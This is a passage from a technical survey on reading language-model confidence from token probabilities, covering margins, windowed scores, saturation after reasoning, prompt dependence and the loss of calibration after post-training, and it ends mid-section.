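A confidence score that takes little compute might show when voting is worthwhile. Bahuguna tried a rule that took four samples and computed their mean entropy over all tokens. If the mean was low, the rule returned the most common of the four answers, and otherwise it held the full vote. On the 151 questions with the necessary data, Qwen's accuracy was 31.84% with this rule, 31.82% with a single sample and 31.79% when it always voted.

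The responses averaged about 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer letter. In a subset of 2,560 responses, mean entropy was 0.2232 nats with the letter and 0.2237 without it, although the letter's own entropy averaged 0.0536. Going from complete certainty to four equally likely letters would raise the mean over 602 tokens by only 0.0023 nats. Bahuguna concludes that mean entropy measured fluency, meaning how predictable the wording was. This illustrates the distinction Ma and colleagues draw between the likelihood of a text and confidence in its answer.

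Bahuguna averaged entropy, but averaging would dilute margins in the same way. Even a 20-nat change in the margin at the answer letter would change the mean over 602 tokens by only 0.03 nats.

### The minimum and the weakest window

The minimum margin avoids dilution, but it tends to fall as responses get longer. Suppose one token in a hundred has a margin below 0.1 nats, independently of the others. A 20-token response then has an 18% chance of containing at least one such token, and a 600-token response has a 99.8% chance. Nearly every long response would look uncertain, often because of a near tie between two synonyms.

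A window smooths out single tokens while still finding a weak passage. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, built a method called DeepConf on this idea. They score each token by the negative average log-probability of its $k$ most probable candidates:

$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_{j,t}$$

The average negative log-probability across the candidates is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very negative log-probabilities. For the four letters of the planet question, it is (1.72 + 0.22 + 5.22 + 4.22)/4, or 2.85. Four equally likely letters would give 1.39.

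Unlike a margin, $C_t$ can be high when the top two candidates are tied. If two letters have a probability of 0.5 each and the other two have log-probabilities of −15, the margin is zero but $C_t$ is 7.85, far above its value for the planet question.

DeepConf averages $C_t$ over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens. The score for a response can be its lowest window, the mean of its lowest 10% of windows, or the mean over its final 2,048 tokens. Fu and colleagues drew 512 responses per problem, kept the 10% with the highest scores, and held a vote weighted by confidence. On problems from the HMMT 2025 mathematics competition, DeepSeek-8B's accuracy rose from 69.6% with plain voting to 79.5% with the lowest 10% of windows and 83.9% with the final tokens. But GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 90.5% and 88.9%, which they attribute to confident mistakes. Their main results don't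 show how much the windows contributed, because they used the whole-response mean only to weight votes and not to discard responses.

The lowest window has a practical advantage, because software can compute it during generation and stop a weak response early. In the best case, stopping early cut the number of generated tokens by 84.7% and slightly raised accuracy.

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) found that chain length is a simpler explanation for much of the signal, at least in a small model. Mallappa used a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to generate 16 responses to each of 500 mathematics problems, then compared right and wrong responses to the same problem. The problems came from MATH500, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K.

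| Score | AUROC, MATH500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 2,048-token window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest response first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Ranking responses by length did at least as well as ranking them by the confidence score, and the score was no better than chance after controlling for length. Confidence drifts slowly over a response, so a longer response has more chances to drift low. When Mallappa followed individual MATH500 responses from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, confidence in the lowest window fell by 0.74. Shuffling the tokens, which removes the slow drift but keeps the same confidence values, reduced the fall to 0.15.

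This does not overturn the results of Fu and colleagues, who used much larger models and harder problems. Only 127 of Mallappa's problems had both right and wrong answers to compare, and many responses were shorter than one window. Still, researchers should compare a windowed score with response length alone before concluding that it measures confidence.

The window's length is also a choice. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) used 64 tokens instead of 2,048 because its problems needed less reasoning. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the lowest-10% score became worse at separating right from wrong responses as the window grew from short to moderate, then improved as it grew further. Two studies that both report a "lowest-window confidence" can therefore be measuring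 quite different things if their windows differ in length.

### The opening tokens and paragraph breaks

Some researchers have looked for a signal at fixed positions in the response. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini argue for and against the merits of student essays while GPT-5-mini graded the arguments. In most comparisons, the best predictor of the grade was the range of log-probabilities over the first three tokens. The best predictor in each comparison had only a modest correlation with the grade, from 0.09 to 0.39, and picking the best of many candidates tends to exaggerate its strength. The grades also measured argument quality, so the result may not carry over to predicting whether a factual answer is right.

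In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) read the first token after each paragraph break. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, "Wait" averaged a probability of 15.4% there in responses with a right final answer and 25.8% in those with a wrong one. Such words may be useful for spotting trouble in a chain of reasoning. But the margin at that position compares "Wait" with "Therefore" or "So", and a wide margin in favor of "Wait" suggests that the final answer is more likely to be wrong.

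### Saturation after reasoning

Filler tokens may dilute an average, so Bahuguna next tried reading only the answer letter, drawing 64 new samples from Qwen2.5-7B for each of the 198 questions. The margin compared the written letter with the most likely other letter. The interface returned five alternatives per token. Of the 12,672 samples, 12,344 had an exact margin and 261 had only a lower bound.

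Bahuguna examined samples whose answer differed from the most common answer to the same question. If the margin reflected doubt about the question, these samples should have had narrower margins. Before looking at 69 previously unanalyzed questions, Bahuguna registered predictions that the median margin of such samples would still be above 15 nats and that more than 60% of them would have margins above 10 nats. Both predictions held, with a median of at least 20.4 nats and at least 75.5% of the samples above 10 nats.

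A margin of 20.4 nats makes the written letter over 700 million times as probable as the runner-up, in samples that contradict the model's usual answer. Bahuguna sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which could explain part of the margin's size but not the pattern. If the interface applied the temperature before returning log-probabilities, the margin at a temperature of 1 would be 14.3 nats, still a ratio of more than a million.

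This is saturation, where nearly every margin is so wide that right and wrong answers look alike. Bahuguna attributes it to the reasoning, which has already fixed the answer by the time the model writes the letter. If so, the variation between samples would come from differences in the reasoning the model wrote. Bahuguna measured only the letter, so the reasoning's role is inferred, but other experiments support it.

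In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested the idea more directly with models that answer questions about images. They measured ranking with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason first raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4%, but the ratio for the probability of the answer tokens fell from 0.432 to 0.219. In a version trained to reason, accuracy was 80.3% and the ratio was 0.011.

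Welch and colleagues then replaced every mention of the final answer in the reasoning with a mask and recomputed the probability of the same answer. On 3,900 questions from another dataset, the ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without any reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The answers were unchanged, so the mentions must have been inflating the model's confidence, whether the answer was right or wrong. The effect could differ in size for text-only models, since all the models tested take images.

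Several studies find that models commit to an answer well before their reasoning ends. Hwang and colleagues cut the reasoning off at successive points, asked for an answer each time, and found that the correct answer's probability often jumped suddenly. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that a single sentence usually takes a model from no clear guess to its final answer. Gemma-4-26B often reached that point after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. In *TERMINATOR* (2026), token confidence spiked where the final answer first appeared in the reasoning. But Thoria and colleagues (2026), as cited by Bahuguna, found a commitment point in only 14 of 23 combinations of model and dataset.

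Reading the answer's probability earlier may not help much, because there may be few intermediate values to read. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found that confidence in the final answer was mostly near 0 or near 1 at each step. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) scores only the reasoning tokens, which avoids saturation but includes the filler tokens again. A third option is to compare the answers from several complete responses. On three of the four datasets that Welch and colleagues used, agreement among ten samples ranked answers better with reasoning than without it. This requires generating ten responses instead of one, and it measures agreement between answers rather than a token-level margin.

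### Across questions and within one question

Bahuguna's margins contained some information about correctness. Among all samples with exact margins, 82.0% of the right answers had margins above 10 nats, compared with 76.2% of the wrong ones, a difference of 5.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.9). But Bahuguna found no detectable difference between right and wrong samples of the same question. The average difference over 186 questions was −1.4 points (interval −5.0 to +2.2).

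Both results can hold because questions differ in difficulty. In this invented example, each of two questions has 100 samples, and a "wide" margin is one above 10 nats:

| | Right samples | Right with a wide margin | Wrong samples | Wrong with a wide margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier question | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Harder question | 20 | 14 (70%) | 80 | 56 (70%) |
| Both together | 100 | 86 (86%) | 100 | 74 (74%) |

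Within each question, right and wrong samples are equally likely to have a wide margin. Across both questions, wide margins are more common among the right samples because most of those come from the easier question. The margin shows which question is easier but not which answers to the same question are right.

A system that gives one answer per question and must decide which answers to flag needs the margin to separate correct from incorrect answers across questions. A system that picks the best of 64 answers to one question needs the margin to do this within the question. Bahuguna credits this distinction to Taubenfeld and colleagues (2025) and notes that Kumaran (2026), who found a link between token confidence and correctness, had only one answer per question. The comparison across questions is usually the relevant one for a self-report, and Bahuguna found a real but small signal there.

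The margin result comes from one small model on one hard benchmark. Bahuguna registered a test on a second model but never evaluated it, because 29% of the responses hit the length limit and scoring only the finished ones would have biased the result. Bahuguna also never built a rule that used the margin to decide when to vote. The data rule out the simple idea that, among answers to the same question, the more certain one is more likely to be right. A rule that acted only on extremely narrow margins, or combined the margin with agreement between samples, might still work.

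### The prompt before the answer

A token score depends on the text before the answer, even when the answer and the aggregation rule are fixed. Kim and Kang measured this dependence by scoring the same guesses after different texts. They tested five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, for a total of 20 settings. The models had originally written their guesses after the marker "Guess:". The score was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities rather than a margin.

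| Instruction to the model | Where the answer starts | Mean token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, then "Answer:" | At the start of the reply | .149 | .568 |
| Question only | After "Answer:" in the reply | .185 | .549 |
| Give only a short guess | After "Answer:" in the reply | .562 | .722 |
| Give a guess and its probability | After "Guess:" in the reply | .732 | .757 |

The last row uses the prompt with which the models had generated the answers. AUROC was higher with this prompt than with the bare question (first row) in all 20 settings, so the prompt must have changed how the scores ranked the answers, not just their scale.

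Most of the improvement came with the instruction to give only a short guess, probably because a model given only a question may be about to write a full sentence. The probability of just "Paris" then partly measures how likely the model is to skip the introduction. Adding a request for a probability to an otherwise identical prompt, with the answer after "Guess:", made almost no difference to the ranking (AUROC changed by −.002).

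The choice of prompt can determine whether token scores look better than stated confidence. The models' stated probabilities had an average AUROC of .702, higher than that of the token score after a bare question but not higher than that of the token score under the prompt used to generate the answers. In 8 of the 20 settings, switching between these prompts reversed which measure was better, by more than the uncertainty in the data. How Kim and Kang combined tokens mattered less. Using only the answer's first token instead of the geometric mean changed the AUROC gap between stated and token confidence by .070 after the bare question and .026 under the generation prompt.

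The prompt effect was at least as large in four bigger models, of up to 72 billion parameters. In base models, which have no instruction tuning, it was weaker and varied in direction. It was also mostly small when the models were given lettered options and answered with one letter. The same difference in AUROC then changed by .043 on average, which is encouraging for margins between option letters. But the changes for Qwen3.5-9B were .173 and .122 on the two datasets tested, so scores for option letters still need checking.

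An answer scores higher after the prompt that generated it. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers to the same questions with the instruction to give only a guess. After the prompt that had generated the first set, that set scored .187 higher than the second, but after a bare question the two differed by only .008. A cut-off chosen for a model's own answers would therefore be too strict for answers from elsewhere. A calibration map fitted after one prompt also worked worse after the other, raising the average Brier score by .049 to .149.

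Stated confidence has a similar weakness. Kim and Kang placed answers they had chosen after "Guess:" and had the models write only the probability. The models gave correct reference answers just .056 more confidence than wrong answers taken from other models. On the trivia questions, they gave one accepted form of a correct answer .114 more confidence than another. When Kim and Kang used the form that received less confidence, the models gave wrong answers slightly more confidence than correct ones.

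All of these tests used short answers in English, without reasoning beforehand. They show that token scores depend on the prompt, but the size of the effect could differ for margins or for answers that follow long reasoning.

### What to specify about a measurement

Kim and Kang recommend reading the score in the prompt that produced the answer when a model's own confidence decides whether to give that answer. Their checklist for published comparisons covers the prompt, the scored answer, the way of combining tokens, the rule for marking answers, and the metrics with their uncertainty. Mallappa would add a comparison with response length. Margins also require a list of permitted candidates and a policy for missing runners-up. A full description for a multiple-choice test might look like this:

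| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Full text, including the chat template; the same prompt generates and scores the answer |
| Generation | Exact model version, temperature 0, no reasoning before the answer |
| Tokens read | The option letter after "Answer:" |
| Score | Log-probability of the written letter minus that of the best other letter, in nats, after merging variants of each letter |
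| Combination | None, because the answer is one token; otherwise the mean, minimum or window, with the window's length |
| Missing values | 20 alternatives requested; number of lower bounds, and of responses with no readable answer |
| Marking | Right if the letter matches the answer key |
| Comparison | Across questions, with one answer to each |
| Results | AUROC with a 95% interval, beside the AUROC of response length if lengths vary; ECE only after fitting a calibration map, with the number of bins |

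## How well margins separate right answers from wrong ones

Margins usually rank right answers above wrong ones better than chance, but how much better varies a lot between tasks. In the experiments below, the AUROC of a margin or probability gap ranges from about 0.5, which is chance level, to about 0.76. Only some of these experiments used a margin in nats; others used the probability gap or the top probability, so part of the evidence for the margin is indirect.

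### Labeling texts

Farr and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They had GPT-4o, Flan UL2 and Llama-3.1 8B label texts from three datasets, one for the author's stance on an issue, one for political ideology, and one for how news coverage framed gun violence. For each model and dataset, they sorted the labels from least to most certain and measured how quickly a person checking them in that order would find the wrong ones. Their score is the area under the curve of the share of wrong labels found against the share of all labels checked, as a percentage. Checking in random order scores 50.

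The margin scored an average of 64.2 across the nine combinations of model and dataset, compared with 57.9 for the top probability and 55.0 for the model's stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

This score looks like an AUROC but is on a different scale. A perfect ranking can't reach 100, because even a person who meets all the wrong labels first needs time to work through them. If a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong, then

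$$\text{area} = \frac{e}{2} + (1-e)\times\text{AUROC}$$

With 30% of the labels wrong, a perfect ranking scores 85. Converting the nine results with the accuracy figures in the paper's appendix gives average AUROCs of about 0.71 for the margin, 0.62 for the top probability and 0.57 for the stated number. (The appendix lists a Mistral model where the rest of the paper has Llama, so the conversion assumes that this is a slip.)

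The margin beat the top probability in six of the nine combinations and never lost by more than 1.2 points. Much of its lead came from a few large wins. When GPT-4o labeled ideology, the margin scored 63.3 and the top probability scored 42.4, which is worse than random. Farr and colleagues note that GPT-4o tended to give its chosen label a low probability even on easy items, presumably because some of the probability went to other tokens. That lowers the top probability but not the margin, which compares only the permitted labels. Dividing the top probability by the total for all the labels would also have fixed this, but they did not test it. Their result therefore supports considering only the permitted labels at least as much as it supports subtracting the runner-up's probability.

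The stated numbers did badly mainly in the two smaller models. GPT-4o's stated numbers scored 66.3, 64.6 and 59.0 on the three datasets. The first two scores were close to those of its margin, 67.1 and 63.3. The best method added up the margins of the models that agreed on a label, and averaged 66.8. Checking the 20% of Flan UL2's stance labels that this method ranked least certain found about half of the errors.

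### Multiple-choice questions

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, with two versions of the prompt. It recorded the probability of the most likely token at the answer letter. With four options, when the margin is above about 3 nats, this top probability must fall in a narrow range, so the results should largely carry over to margins.

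Average AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which answered the questions barely better than chance, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. Models that answered more questions correctly tended to have a higher AUROC (correlation 0.83). Most of the models were overconfident, and calibration error was not significantly correlated with accuracy (−0.21).

Plaut and colleagues also tried the top logit by itself. It ranked answers worse than the top probability did in 10 of the 12 models that provided logits. For Llama 3 70B, the AUROC was 0.73 with the top logit and 0.82 with the top probability. This makes sense because a logit only has meaning relative to the other logits.

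Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared the probability gap with the top probability directly, on five small models. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, a set that targets common misconceptions. The models did not write a letter. Phalod computed the log-probability of each option's full text, divided by its number of tokens, applied softmax to the results and took the most probable option as the answer. The gap and the top probability in this table both come from those length-normalized scores:

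| Dataset and model | Top probability | Probability gap | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.585 | 0.886 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.578 | 0.765 |
| ARC-Challenge, Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.573 | 0.759 |
| ARC-Challenge, TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.505 | 0.525 |
| ARC-Challenge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.514 | 0.463 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen-7B | 0.593 | 0.640 | 0.667 |
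| TruthfulQA, Qwen-1.5B | 0.611 | 0.643 | 0.548 |
| TruthfulQA, Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.625 | 0.608 |
| TruthfulQA, TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.562 | 0.518 | 0.363 |
| TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.614 | 0.617 | 0.494 |

The gap beat the top probability in nine of the ten rows, but only by 0.003 to 0.047, much less than the margin's lead in the labeling experiment. Here both scores cover only the permitted options, which strengthens the suspicion that stray tokens explain much of the difference in Farr and colleagues' results.

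Length normalization probably weakened both scores. Suppose one option is a single token with a log-probability of −1.0, and another has three tokens with log-probabilities of −1.2, −0.1 and −0.2. The sums favor the shorter option, −1.0 to −1.5. The averages favor the longer one, −0.5 to −1.0, because its last two tokens are easy to predict given the first. Phalod also computed the top probability from the unnormalized sums, and for Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge this gave an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.555 from the averages. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the sums sometimes pick a different answer. Still, the choice between sums and averages mattered far more than the choice between gap and top probability. Nobody has reported results for the gap on this test using unnormalized sums.

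P(True) reached 0.886 for the same model and dataset, possibly because only 60% of the answers selected by length-normalized score were right and Qwen-7B could detect many of the mistakes when prompted to check them. If so, P(True) was partly making up for errors in the scoring method, and would gain less on answers that the model generated itself. It was also unreliable on TruthfulQA, where it scored right answers below wrong ones more often than not for TinyLlama, and a small change to the prompt moved its result for Qwen-1.5B from 0.548 to 0.620. Even where P(True) ranked answers best, it was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.239 compared with 0.166 for the top probability.

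### Code

In code, an answer has no single token to read. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, used the probability gap averaged over every token of a program, as the uqlm library defines it. They gave 1,055 Python problems, 386 Java problems and 270 SQL problems to five models from OpenAI and Google. A Python or Java program counted as right if it passed all the tests, and an SQL query if its output matched the reference. The table gives the mean AUROC over the five models:

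| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability gap | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Average token probability (geometric mean) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Highest entropy at any token | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Functional entropy, from ten extra samples | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The average gap beat the plain average of token probabilities in only 4 of the 15 combinations of model and programming language. Both averages did worse than scores based on the single least certain token, as one would expect if most of a program is predictable boilerplate. Using the lowest gap in the program instead of the average might also help, but Bouchard and colleagues did not test this.

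The gap was weakest for Gemini-2.5-Pro, one of the strongest models. The model solved 91% of the Python problems, but the gap's AUROC was only 0.554 on them and 0.517 on SQL. This goes against the trend Plaut and colleagues found, in which more accurate models had better rankings. Gemini-2.5-Pro reasons before it writes the program, so saturation is one possible explanation. For SQL, Bouchard and colleagues suggest that the rigid syntax makes tokens highly probable whether or not the query is right.

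### Steps in a mathematical solution

An early mistake can spoil the rest of a solution, so it would be useful to know whether models go wrong at uncertain tokens. Li, Su and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sample Smart, Not Hard* to choose better rules for sampling tokens. They fed models a reference solution token by token, and at each position recorded the top probability and how the model ranked the true next token.

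The model's first choice was more often the true token when the top probability was high. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, when the top probability was above 0.8, the first choice matched the reference 90.7% of the time and the second choice 3.9%. When the top probability was very low, models of every size had poor accuracy. When the models wrote their own solutions, those with more positions where the top probability was below 0.3 less often reached the right final answer. Longer solutions have more such positions, so length may explain part of that decline. Mallappa found the same confound in windowed scores.

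Li and colleagues then changed how the model picks tokens at uncertain positions. Their simplest rule takes the most probable token when its probability is below 0.3 and samples normally otherwise. With a vote over 32 responses, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K from 38.6% to 40.6%. A rule that excluded tokens whose rank was seldom correct at the current level of confidence reached 47.1%. The existing min-*p* rule, which discards tokens far less probable than the top one, reached 46.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing unlikely tokens, and measuring how often each rank is correct added little.

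The experiment measured top probability rather than margins, and it counted a token as correct only if it matched the reference. Predicting "so" where the reference had "therefore" counted as wrong, which exaggerates how often uncertainty signals a real mistake.

### Wide margins on wrong answers

When a model's first choice is wrong, the runner-up is often wrong too. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that models got wrong with an average token probability of at least 0.95, and checked where the right answer's first token ranked among the model's predictions. In Mistral-7B, it was in the top two for only 10% of the errors on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and works, and 24% of those on TriviaQA. Its median rank was 42 on PopQA and 6 on TriviaQA. When the right answer ranks that low, a wide margin only means that one wrong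 answer is well ahead of another, or of a meaningless word fragment.

A learned misconception has this effect, because a popular falsehood can be far more common in the training text than its correction. Asking the model to check itself may not help, because the check relies on the same mistaken associations. Phalod's results are consistent with this. For Qwen-7B, P(True) fell from 0.886 on ARC-Challenge to 0.667 on TruthfulQA, while the gap rose from 0.585 to 0.640. But the datasets differ in other ways, so misconceptions may not fully explain these changes.

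A model can be confidently wrong even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then put a harmless-looking passage before each one. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project; in another, two students take a test. The model then got some of the questions wrong.

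To decide which of these errors were highly certain, Simhi and colleagues used three measures, including the probability gap at the first token of the answer. For each measure, they set the cut-off that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still scored above the cut-off. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%, across several models, prompts and measures of certainty.

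These errors were more than random noise around the cut-off. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the errors that were highly certain by the gap measure overlapped by 18% between the two versions of the prompt, compared with 2% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. Certain questions seem prone to confident mistakes. This is a problem for any cut-off on the margin, because asking again in a slightly different way will often reproduce the same wide margin.

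After writing a flawed argument, a model can also assign nearly all the probability to a wrong answer, as with the letter A after the faulty argument for Venus. Bahuguna's results suggest that this effect can saturate the margin.

Even among very confident answers, the margin helps somewhat to separate right from wrong. Huang and colleagues took 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of two models, all with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The margin separated them with an AUROC of 0.609 for Mistral-7B and 0.697 for Qwen3-8B. The average probability did slightly better, at 0.661 and 0.723, and entropy better still, at 0.686 and 0.732. Agreement among ten samples was almost useless, at 0.535 and 0.516. Sampling helps when a model's mistakes vary between attempts, but these models usually repeated the same wrong answer. For code, by contrast, comparing samples worked best.

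### Narrow margins on right answers

Some right answers should have narrow margins. If only two answers are possible and the probabilities are calibrated, a first choice with a margin of 0.5 nats is right 62% of the time. A cut-off that rejects all such answers will reject more right ones than wrong ones.

Other narrow margins occur because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Suppose a question asks who wrote *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, and the model gives the first token a probability of 0.48 for "Mark", 0.46 for "Samuel" and 0.03 for "Charles". The margin is 0.04 nats, so the model seems almost evenly split between two answers. But Mark Twain was the pen name of Samuel Clemens, so both leading tokens probably start a right answer. Adding their probabilities before comparing them with "Charles" gives a margin of log(0.94/0.03), or 3.44 nats. Merging "B" with " B" for an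 option letter is the same correction, but software can't tell from the tokens alone that "Mark" and "Samuel" lead to the same person.

Simhi and colleagues found many right answers with low certainty, even on questions that the model reliably answered correctly. They did not separate low certainty caused by competing wordings from low certainty caused by real hesitation, so the share due to wording is unknown. Separating them would require finding out which answer the runner-up token leads to. Software could force the model to start with that token, let it finish, and compare the two answers. If they mean the same thing, the narrow margin between the two tokens is little evidence of whether the answer is right. This test requires generating one more response, and a person or program still has to judge whether the answers match.

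The problem is worse in code, where programmers can name variables and arrange loops in many ways without changing what the program does. Functional entropy, the best score in the code table, addresses this by ignoring the wording. Bouchard and colleagues sampled ten more programs for each problem and had Gemini-2.5-Flash judge which of the eleven would always give the same outputs for the same inputs. They grouped the equivalent programs and computed the entropy of the groups, so a model counts as certain if all eleven programs do the same thing, even if they are written differently.

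The result depends on a good judge of equivalence. When Bouchard and colleagues replaced Gemini with a model that judges whether one piece of ordinary prose implies another, the replacement put nearly all the programs in a single group, and the AUROC of the entropy fell to near chance in almost every case. With Gemini as the judge, five extra samples gave most of the benefit of ten, but the method still takes several times as much computing as reading a margin from an existing response.

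For labels and option letters, the developer chooses the wording in advance, which mostly removes competition between wordings. This may be one reason margins did better in the labeling experiment than the average gap did on Java and SQL.

### Calibration before and after post-training

A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually by fine-tuning it on example responses and then rewarding it for responses that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct. Post-training often concentrates the next-token distribution, which widens margins on right and wrong answers alike.

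In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues worked mostly with base models, but they also briefly tested a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it appeared very miscalibrated. They attributed this to reinforcement learning, which tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever gets the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which shrinks every margin without changing their ranking, largely fixed the problem on several tasks. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that a temperature change could not fix.

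OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is a standard reference for the same contrast between base and post-trained models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it as evidence that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. It adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

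More recent models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, using the probabilities the models assigned to the four option letters. The post-trained versions were tested both with and without the chat template, the hidden markers that divide a conversation into turns.

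| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, no template | ECE, post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Accuracy rose and calibration got worse in all six models. On average, post-training added 0.131 to ECE, and the template added another 0.027. The changed weights therefore caused most of the calibration loss, and removing the template would recover only a small part of it. The larger model in each family lost less calibration than the smaller one. These figures count the probabilities of all four options, so they are not directly comparable with an ECE computed only on the chosen answers.

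Huang and colleagues followed one family of models through each stage of post-training. They started from Llama-3.1-8B and used the published checkpoints of Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, to answer 22,267 factual questions. The last column here comes from dividing their count of confident right answers by the count of all confident answers:

| Stage | Mean margin at the first token (nats) | Answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 | Share of those that were right |
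|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.26 | 6.8% | 96% |
| After fine-tuning on example responses | 1.47 | 14.4% | 92% |
| After training on preferred responses | 1.78 | 24.1% | 88% |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 2.02 | 28.5% | 87% |

The paper emphasizes that confident errors became 13.7 times as common between the first stage and the last. Most of that increase comes from the number of confident answers, which grew by a factor of 4.2. The error rate among those answers grew by a factor of 3.3, from about 4% to 13%. The higher error rate matters more for a self-report, because a confidence of 0.95 or more was accurate in the base model but too high in the final one.

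Across five other pairs of base and post-trained models, the same calculation gives 96% to 97% right for the base models and 74% to 90% after post-training. The direction of these changes is more trustworthy than their size, because some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. For example, one table lists 38 confident errors for a Llama base model and another lists 63 for the same model.

Huang and colleagues partly blame the training objective. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a positive constant, and its slope is

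$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The slope shrinks as $\Delta$ grows but never reaches zero, so increasing $\Delta$ always improves the objective. Because $\Delta$ compares two whole responses rather than the top two tokens, a larger $\Delta$ doesn't necessarily mean a wider margin at every token. But in one experiment, the mean margin at the first token grew from 3.61 to 4.51 nats over ten passes of DPO on Mistral-7B, while ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%.

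With a version of the objective that stops rewarding $\Delta$ above a ceiling, the margin reached only 3.77 nats and accuracy stayed at 47.6%. ECE still rose to 0.363, so widening margins can't be the only reason calibration got worse. Ten passes is also an extreme test, and the two versions were almost the same after a single pass.

Post-training doesn't always harm the ranking or the calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) applied more reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been trained with it. AUROC barely changed, from 0.806 to 0.809, while accuracy improved and ECE fell slightly. Supervised fine-tuning on the same tasks restored good calibration. In the Tülu models, by contrast, overconfidence began with supervised fine-tuning. The training data may explain the difference, since a model trained on right answers to one type of question can learn how often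 it is right on that type, but general chat examples teach it little about this.

Reasoning complicates the comparison between base and post-trained models. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence in an answer's meaning, counting all its wordings together. Base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered immediately. On mathematics problems, they became underconfident when they reasoned first. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct, another set of mathematics problems. Lowering every confidence would therefore improve their calibration on OpenMathInstruct but worsen it on GSM8K.

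The main change since 2022 is that researchers can now trace overconfidence to particular stages of training. Almost all of this work uses open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. Several of the newest closed models return no log-probabilities, so outside researchers can't test whether the same pattern holds in them.

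## Converting a margin into a probability of being right

If only two tokens are possible, a margin of 1.10 nats gives the top token a probability of 0.75. This is the probability of the token, so a developer who shows users "75% sure" may misstate how often answers with that margin are right. Measuring that requires a record of such answers marked right or wrong.

A calibration map turns such a record into a formula. Suppose that a developer has fitted this one, with invented numbers, to the margins of four-option questions:

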